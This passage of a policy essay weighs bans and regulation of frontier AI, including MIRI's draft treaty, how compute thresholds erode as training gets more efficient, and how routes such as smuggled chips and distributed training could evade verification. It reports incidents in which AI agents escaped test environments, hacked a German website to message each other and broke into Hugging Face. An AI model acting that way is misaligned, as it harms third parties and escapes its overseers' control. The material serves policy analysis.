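The Sanders–Casar bill could also obstruct safety research directly. A laboratory may keep a deceptive model to study deception, and a ban on possessing any deceptive system would cover that model unless the law exempted research.

### Delayed benefits and state power

How much delayed medicines should count against a halt depends on how many lives AI would save and how much the halt would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year and a halt would delay it by ten years, leading to 50 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. If AI would instead prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each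 year, the delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, and the halt would have to cut the risk by almost 4 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 percent should reject a halt in that case, unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

A ban on superintelligence alone would delay fewer of AI's benefits than a broader ban. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful in biology and is nowhere near general intelligence. If specialised systems like it can deliver most of the medical benefits, banning superintelligence would delay few of them.

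Critics also worry about the power a ban would give governments. If Anyone Builds It replies that governments already prohibit dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that enforcement could leave ordinary people alone as long as frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Unlike a state project, the ban it proposes would also bar governments from building a superintelligence of their own. But a ban that had to last for decades would need wider controls as the necessary hardware became cheaper, and a government could use those controls for other purposes. Even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting bad lock-in as medium under a halt, the same as under light government involvement.

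### A ban in one country

The Sanders–Casar bill would bind developers in the United States, where all the current leaders are. It would require the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Chinese models are eight or nine months behind, so an American pause longer than that could put Chinese companies in the lead if they kept up their pace. If those companies were less careful than the American ones, the ban would have stopped the safer developers.

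Casar has acknowledged this objection and replied, according to Roll Call, that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That supports binding rules but doesn't address China. A better reply is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, write that Chinese developers have used public access to American models to make versions nearly as strong. With no new American models to copy, they might slow down. It is also unclear whether Chinese developers are more reckless than American ones. The fact that none of them signed the White House Accord is weak evidence, since the Accord was an American arrangement.

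ControlAI thinks a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, but it opposes a domestic ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that a country loses nothing by giving up a superintelligence it could not control, since the system would threaten that country's own government first. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a supporter of a similar ban in Britain who called such a system "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". But data centres and today's models are useful to armies, scientists and businesses, so Leahy and Alfour regard giving them up while other countries keep them as "unilateral disarmament".

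The bill they have in mind is probably much like the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March alongside Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

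Leahy and Alfour also think such a ban would fail to prevent superintelligence, because companies could keep training in their existing data centres and put more money into better methods. They cite an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that a model equivalent to GPT-2, which may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, now costs around $73. Some of that fall comes from better chips, but it shows how much more a fixed budget can buy over time. Companies could also build abroad, although the moratorium bill includes export controls on advanced chips to discourage this. A shortage of data centres would probably still slow companies down, so the ban might delay superintelligence even if it could not prevent it.

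ControlAI's distinction between useful systems and uncontrollable ones is hard to apply because developers can't tell when one is about to become the other. A country that banned only superintelligence might therefore still build it by mistake, while a country that also banned systems well short of superintelligence would give up some of the useful ones that Leahy and Alfour want to keep. They would regulate those useful systems, and the chips they depend on, through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

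### What a pause has to be used for

If the first superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe no matter when people build it, a ten-year pause that changes nothing else leaves that chance at 20 percent. The pause gives everyone ten more years of life, which is worth having, but it only postpones the danger. To reduce the danger, people have to use the time to make the eventual system safer or to make sure they can stop again.

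Alignment research comes first, and it needs money and staff, which companies might withdraw when they have no new models to sell. Researchers and officials also need to agree early on what evidence would count as success. For example, they might require that independent teams can find hidden goals that others deliberately trained into a model. If they wait until the end of the ban to choose the test, companies that have spent years unable to train new models will press for an easy one.

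During the pause, governments would have to build most of the Off Switch, including an emergency plan, so that they could stop development again if the first systems developed afterwards behaved badly. They would also need to limit the build-up of chips and methods or prepare to release it gradually. A country that had paused alone would need to bring its rivals into an agreement before it lost its lead.

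The existing proposals differ widely in what they require before development resumes. The Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus on safety a condition, but doesn't specify who decides when that consensus exists. The Sanders–Casar pause on the most capable legal AI systems ends when the new department has staff and rules, which could happen without any progress on alignment. The department could make up for this by writing strict rules and refusing charters to companies that can't meet them.

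## Could a ban be enforced?

The United States could probably enforce a ban on its own companies, because only a handful of them train frontier models, their data centres are enormous, and courts can order them to hand over records. An international ban would be harder to enforce. A government that has stopped its own developers will want evidence that its rivals have stopped theirs, so the ban needs verification, the means by which the parties check on each other.

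MIRI has written the most detailed plan for enforcing a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is a complete draft treaty with commentary. The paper describes its numbers as best guesses that would need revision.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Each member would promise not to build superintelligence, and to stop anyone in its territory from building it or doing work that would "materially advance" towards it. The draft treats any unauthorised training run over its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to show that the run was too big, not prove what its makers intended.

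The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the compute thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could also train existing models further, using up to 10^23 operations. Many of those models are open-weight, so nobody can recall them, but governments can try to limit how much people improve them.

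These limits are strict, with the ban starting at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Governments would register chips to enforce the thresholds. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Members would have 120 days to list their clusters and move them there, and would then update the list every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Other inspectors would watch the chip factories and follow each new chip to a declared site.

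Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning work that the owners had declared. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a site with slow cables could run models but not easily train them. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

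The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Each country would police its own researchers, but American and Chinese officials could also interview them and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

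If a member suspected a hidden project, it could request a "challenge inspection" of the site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum abroad. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Blocking an inspection would itself look suspicious, and the draft encourages both countries to keep using their own spies and satellites.

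A country that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to comply, so Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

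### Why the plan depends on chips

Few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most of them and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A country would struggle to copy this whole supply chain in secret, though China already makes some notable AI chips.

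Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs big power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the draft's ban threshold and to do 10^26 operations. These times are based on the draft's assumption that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations per second. The last column gives the draft's estimates of how hard each size is to find.

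| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

The draft's timetable follows the same order. Authorities would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. The early stages would cover most of the world's AI computing power, because it is concentrated in a few very large sites.

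A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the 10^24 limit in under two weeks and, according to the draft, might not be found. Inspectors would therefore need sales records and informants as well as satellites.

### Smuggled chips and secret research

Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large secret project if someone gathered them in one place. Under the draft, China's government would have to find and declare these chips, and American officials would have to judge whether it had declared them all.

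In 2026 Congress investigated Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US officials suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Department investigators began looking into the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which found no public charges or court filings as of December 1, 2026. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records.

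On December 1 Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, told two House committees in a prepared statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that after the 11-hour interview Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Meeks was describing a closed session, and his account doesn't establish that Megaspeed sent the chips. Gioino also reports that the committee's Republicans said Huang couldn't recall, or didn't know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

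If the allegation is true, a large buyer got around American export controls even though officials had suspected it for months. MIRI's draft would make this harder, because inspectors would follow each chip to its destination instead of relying on the seller to know its customer. Some members of Congress also want exported chips to be easier to track. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), three Republican chairmen call for the immediate passage of several bills, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, that act would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

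But better tracking helps only if officials act on what they find. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The department says it acted properly. A government enforcing a ban would face similar pressure from companies with far more to lose.

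Distributed training is another way around the controls. Suppose 100 sites each hold 15 H100s, just under the limit for registration. Together they could do 10^24 operations in about eight days if the connections between them caused no delay. In practice, ordinary internet links would slow them down a great deal. The draft would count chips working together as one cluster wherever they were, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected, which is why the draft bans research on making distributed training efficient.

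Secret research is the hardest of these to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers can look for a better training method without buying chips or building anything. MIRI hopes that few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employed about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical. Intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them, but would have more trouble tracking talented newcomers or researchers whose own government was hiding them.

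### Thresholds that weaken every year

The faster training methods improve, the faster a compute threshold weakens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If so, a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 operations could do in two years what takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations today, and in about two years and seven months what takes 10^26 today.

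The estimate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, and MIRI uses three. The same hundredfold gain would take just over four years at threefold annual progress, and between six and seven years at twofold. Progress can also come in jumps. The conference version of the draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

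Small training runs may benefit less from algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale and become more valuable as runs grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research that attributes most of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to such improvements, leaving only a factor of about 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale. This is reassuring about hidden clusters of a few dozen chips, but less so about runs near 10^24 operations, which are large enough to benefit from many of the improvements. OpenAI used fewer operations than that to train GPT-3 in 2020.

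The thresholds may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of these totals had typically been too high. By the table's figures, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. A developer would also need chips for experiments and knowledge of Anthropic's methods.

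In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, and that its most capable ones may have used more compute. If only those models have the dangerous abilities, the inspectors' job is easier for now than the figure suggests.

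In an ordinary law, a poorly set compute threshold is a minor problem that legislators can fix. Biden's reporting rule, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have missed most of the year's Claude models. Officials would have lost some early warning, but they could have lowered the threshold once they noticed. Setting it too low would mainly have meant extra paperwork.

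A ban has less room for error. If its threshold is too high, a developer may legally build the system that the ban was meant to prevent. If governments keep lowering the threshold, they outlaw more harmless work and have to find smaller clusters. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 operations to 10^22 to keep the same protection, and 16 H100s can do 10^22 operations in a week. MIRI's limits on research are supposed to prevent this. If they slowed efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, the hundredfold gain would take more than 11 years.

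### What could replace a compute threshold?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do instead of limiting compute. They propose a compute limit because a model's abilities become clear only after training, which is too late if a model can be dangerous while still in the laboratory.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better pretraining methods lower the loss, so a company couldn't evade the limit by pretraining more efficiently, as it could if the limit were on the number of computing operations. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded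 for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Governments could instead limit the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies log every job and its chip-hours. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. They think cheating would defeat their basic method, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Such a limit would cover small experiments as well as big training runs. It would need to cap the amount of compute, not just the share, because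 20 percent of a company's compute can be more than 66 percent of what it had a year or two earlier.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that covers some harmless work to one that lets companies relabel capabilities research as something else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how well they oversee their AI agents, and that outside evaluators check the figures.

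These measures suit ordinary laws, which apply to known companies that auditors can visit. They could strengthen a ban inside declared facilities, but they can't reveal undeclared ones.

### Three weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union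 had a veto. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects a big secret project to be discovered. It also supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, although this one came forward more than a decade late. Frontier training is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory, because it still needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But research into better training methods is at least as hard to detect as biological research.

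Inspectors check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, which shows that private industry can tolerate foreign inspections. Syria still cheated. It joined in 2013 under heavy pressure but did not declare its full stockpile, and international investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017. The destruction of an AI model would be harder to verify than that of a nerve agent, because anyone with the model's weights could copy them and hide the copy. The major powers had also largely lost interest in chemical weapons by the time they gave them up, but they are still interested in AI.

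The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a ban on AGI. It forbids most members to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks their nuclear material. Like AI chips, this material is scarce and hard to make. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Iraq nevertheless ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

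The nuclear comparison gets weaker over time because the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while clever programming won't reduce the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the agency counts as enough for a bomb. The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while MIRI asks the leaders in AI to stop first. The world has so far survived the spread of the bomb to four more countries, but MIRI thinks it would not survive a single superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that treaties like these show that such measures are feasible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

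### Would states cheat anyway?

A sceptic could argue that a ban might fail even if inspectors caught most violations. A government could declare its large data centres honestly but keep a few thousand smuggled chips at a military base, where a small team looked for better methods. Its rivals couldn't rule this out, so they might start hidden projects of their own. Inspectors would have to find every hidden project, perhaps for decades, while the number of chips needed to succeed fell each year.

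A ban becomes harder to enforce as AI gets better at AI research. Under the draft, countries may keep running existing models, partly because, as of August 2025, these didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Someone could therefore use a permitted model in a permitted data centre to do forbidden research. According to the conference version of the draft, once AI can automate much of its own development, governments must control the running of models as well as their training. That would require much more intrusive monitoring and would weaken one of the draft's main incentives to join, which is that members may keep using their AI.

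In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, MIRI replies that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because superintelligence would kill them too. They would want to help catch anyone who tried. A leader who disagreed would still face a coalition of powerful countries prepared to use force. MIRI admits that a reckless government might go ahead if it expected a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but MIRI thinks the evidence rules out such favourable odds.

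Scher and colleagues themselves report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, which is much closer to the reckless government's odds than to certain death. A leader who accepted that figure might support a treaty and still want a secret project in case the other side had one. Something like this happened with biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their programme too. Inspections would reduce such suspicions if governments trusted the results.

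MIRI also argues that enforcement has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the first atomic bombs, few countries have them, and a delay that long might be enough for AI. If some developers evaded a ban, the length of the delay would depend heavily on the limits on research. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three years to do 10^26 operations. If its team made training six times as efficient in the first year, it could then get the same result in just over six months. If the team managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, it would still need more than two years.

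## When does regulation make AI development safer?

Enforcing a ban means looking for people who are hiding, whereas a regulator mostly deals with companies that want to stay in business and have known data centres and customers they could lose. These companies also have less reason to cheat, because they are allowed to keep building AI. But that means the dangerous work continues, and regulation makes it safer only if the rules change what developers do.

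The race model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how a binding minimum safety level could help. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4, because the follower would cut precautions to overtake a more careful leader. Suppose a regulator requires both teams to stay at 0.7 or above. The follower can no longer gain much by cutting precautions, so the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to just over 10 percent. Even a minimum of 0.3, below the leader's original level, would let the leader raise its safety to almost 0.5. These results assume that the regulator can measure precautions and that every serious competitor is under the same rule.

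### Six tools, from mild to strong

The mildest tool is disclosure, which makes developers publish how they assess and limit dangers. It works indirectly, by letting employees, journalists and customers compare a company's promises with its conduct, and by helping officials learn enough to write better rules later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own precautions and then checks their claims about those precautions.

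Incident reporting can help AI companies learn from each other's near misses before they repeat them, but companies don't always disclose incidents voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), the public heard about it only in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Even a strict reporting rule might not have produced a warning before the Hugging Face break-in in July, because the officials seem to have learned of the May incident long after it happened. Reporting rules therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor, since companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

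A company's own testers work for people who want to release the product on time. Outside testers have less reason to play down what they find, as long as the company can't choose the most lenient ones, but they need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI, the US testing body, could keep up with their releases. It adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

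A developer that expects to be held liable for the harm it causes has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and officials don't have to know which precautions those are. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, as long as the law has no blanket exemption for companies that followed the rules. Since no company can pay more than it owns, lawmakers could also require insurance, and an insurer would want to inspect a laboratory before covering it.

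Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to convince officials that a model is safe enough before going ahead with it. Without licensing, officials have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. But if nobody can reliably check whether a very capable system is aligned, a licence shows only that the system passed the available tests.

Limits on the pace of development are the strongest form of regulation short of a ban. They would give researchers across the industry the kind of extra time that Anthropic took on its own in November 2026, without putting any one company behind its rivals. A bill from Rep. George Whitesides's office would start by having CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a stronger bill, which State Senator Josh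 Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. It would cap the compute a large developer uses to build more capable systems. Developers would report each month how they divided their compute among research, reducing risks and serving customers, and independent parties would verify the figures.

### Binding rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most demanding AI law in force. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

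These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and normally send the state an assessment of the risks from internal use every three months. The law forbids materially false statements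 about these risks.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 requires developers to disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the bill's strictest requirements.

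New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its results can't be judged yet. It resembles California's SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how states kept passing AI laws even though the Trump administration treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle in the race with China. The federal government has only voluntary arrangements, such as the White House Accord.

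### What have companies done differently?

Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a company that breaks a safety promise may also be breaking the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this might be a breach of the law. A few years earlier, it would only have been an embarrassment. But if the accusation is right, the law did not make OpenAI keep its promise, and a private group raised the alarm.

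The documents that companies publish are weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before the law existed. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer that already included the required information in its model reports would comply with that part of the law automatically.

SB 53 also did not cover the most important incident of its first year, the OpenAI hack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports this gap and says that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers it a mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts the state laws with a federal draft that would count some incidents even if they caused no actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Early warnings often come from incidents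 in which nobody was hurt, so a definition that requires harm excludes many of the most useful reports.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the break-in probably didn't qualify, because Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to cover cybersecurity incidents through its guidelines, which carry weight but are easier to challenge than the Act itself.

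Even so, the EU may be the first to use serious enforcement powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law applies to a model once it is on sale but not during some of the most dangerous experiments.

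Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. The company had also tightened its monitoring after the break-in, but publicity seems to explain both changes better than any legal duty does.

Critics had predicted that companies would comply mostly on paper. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law gives officials no emergency powers if they discover that a catastrophe is about to happen. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for stronger laws,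 though they agree California needs better evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. The first year supports both views, since outsiders have more information but there is little sign that any model is safer as a result.

### Rules for the wrong company

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer makes a general model, and another company, such as a medical software firm, adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the second company can make products less safe, even though the danger depends on the use.

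In the model, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much safety to build in, and finally the adapter decides how much more to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product and nothing else about it varies. Suppose revenue is twice the product's final safety level and the two companies have agreed to split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

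Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8, which is below the product's current level of 1.0. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.8 even without its help. If the developer does no safety work, it has no costs and still collects half of the revenue of 1.6, which is 0.8. This is more than its old profit of 0.75, so it stops working on safety. The adapter does only the required minimum, and safety falls to 0.8.

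| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adapter must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Developer must reach 1.0, adapter 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 for the adapter alone lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues find that this can happen whenever the developer would have invested something in safety without the rule and the adapter would have made a profit.

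Rules for both companies work like a contract that neither can break. In the last row, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Both would already have preferred this result, but neither could rely on the other to spend the money. Laufer and colleagues also study a version in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Well-placed minimums for both companies can raise both performance and safety in that version too, because each company can invest knowing that the other has to invest too.

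The model supports putting duties on the developers of general AI models, as the EU and California do, even if hospitals and banks already have their own rules. It applies less well to loss of control. Customers may pay for a medical program that makes fewer mistakes, but they don't pay a developer to contain a prototype they will never see, and no other company is adapting a prototype that is still in the laboratory.

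### When precautions cost more than they save

A rule can also do harm by slowing down work that wasn't very dangerous. *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, gives a condition under which this happens. In its evolutionary model of the race, developers gradually copy whichever approach has earned more, and a careless developer risks only its own winnings.

Suppose a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability p, and that most of the reward comes from finishing first. Two careless developers finish s times as soon as two careful ones, and the winner keeps its prize with probability 1 − p. Being careless is therefore better for the pair when

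s(1 − p) > 1, which simplifies to p < 1 − 1/s.

If carelessness doubles a developer's speed, the threshold is a 50 percent chance that carelessness causes failure. Below that, a rule that makes everyone careful does more harm by delaying development than good by preventing failures.

An individual developer is tempted to be careless at much higher risks, because it can take the whole prize from a careful rival. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, it gains from being careless until the risk p reaches 1 − 1/(3s), where s is a careless developer's speed relative to a careful one. At double speed, that threshold is 83 percent. In this model, regulation helps when the risk is between 50 and 83 percent. Regulation does harm below that range, and developers are careful without it above that range. Han and colleagues (2021) found that punishing careless developers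 can hold back useful innovation, while rewarding careful ones avoids this problem.

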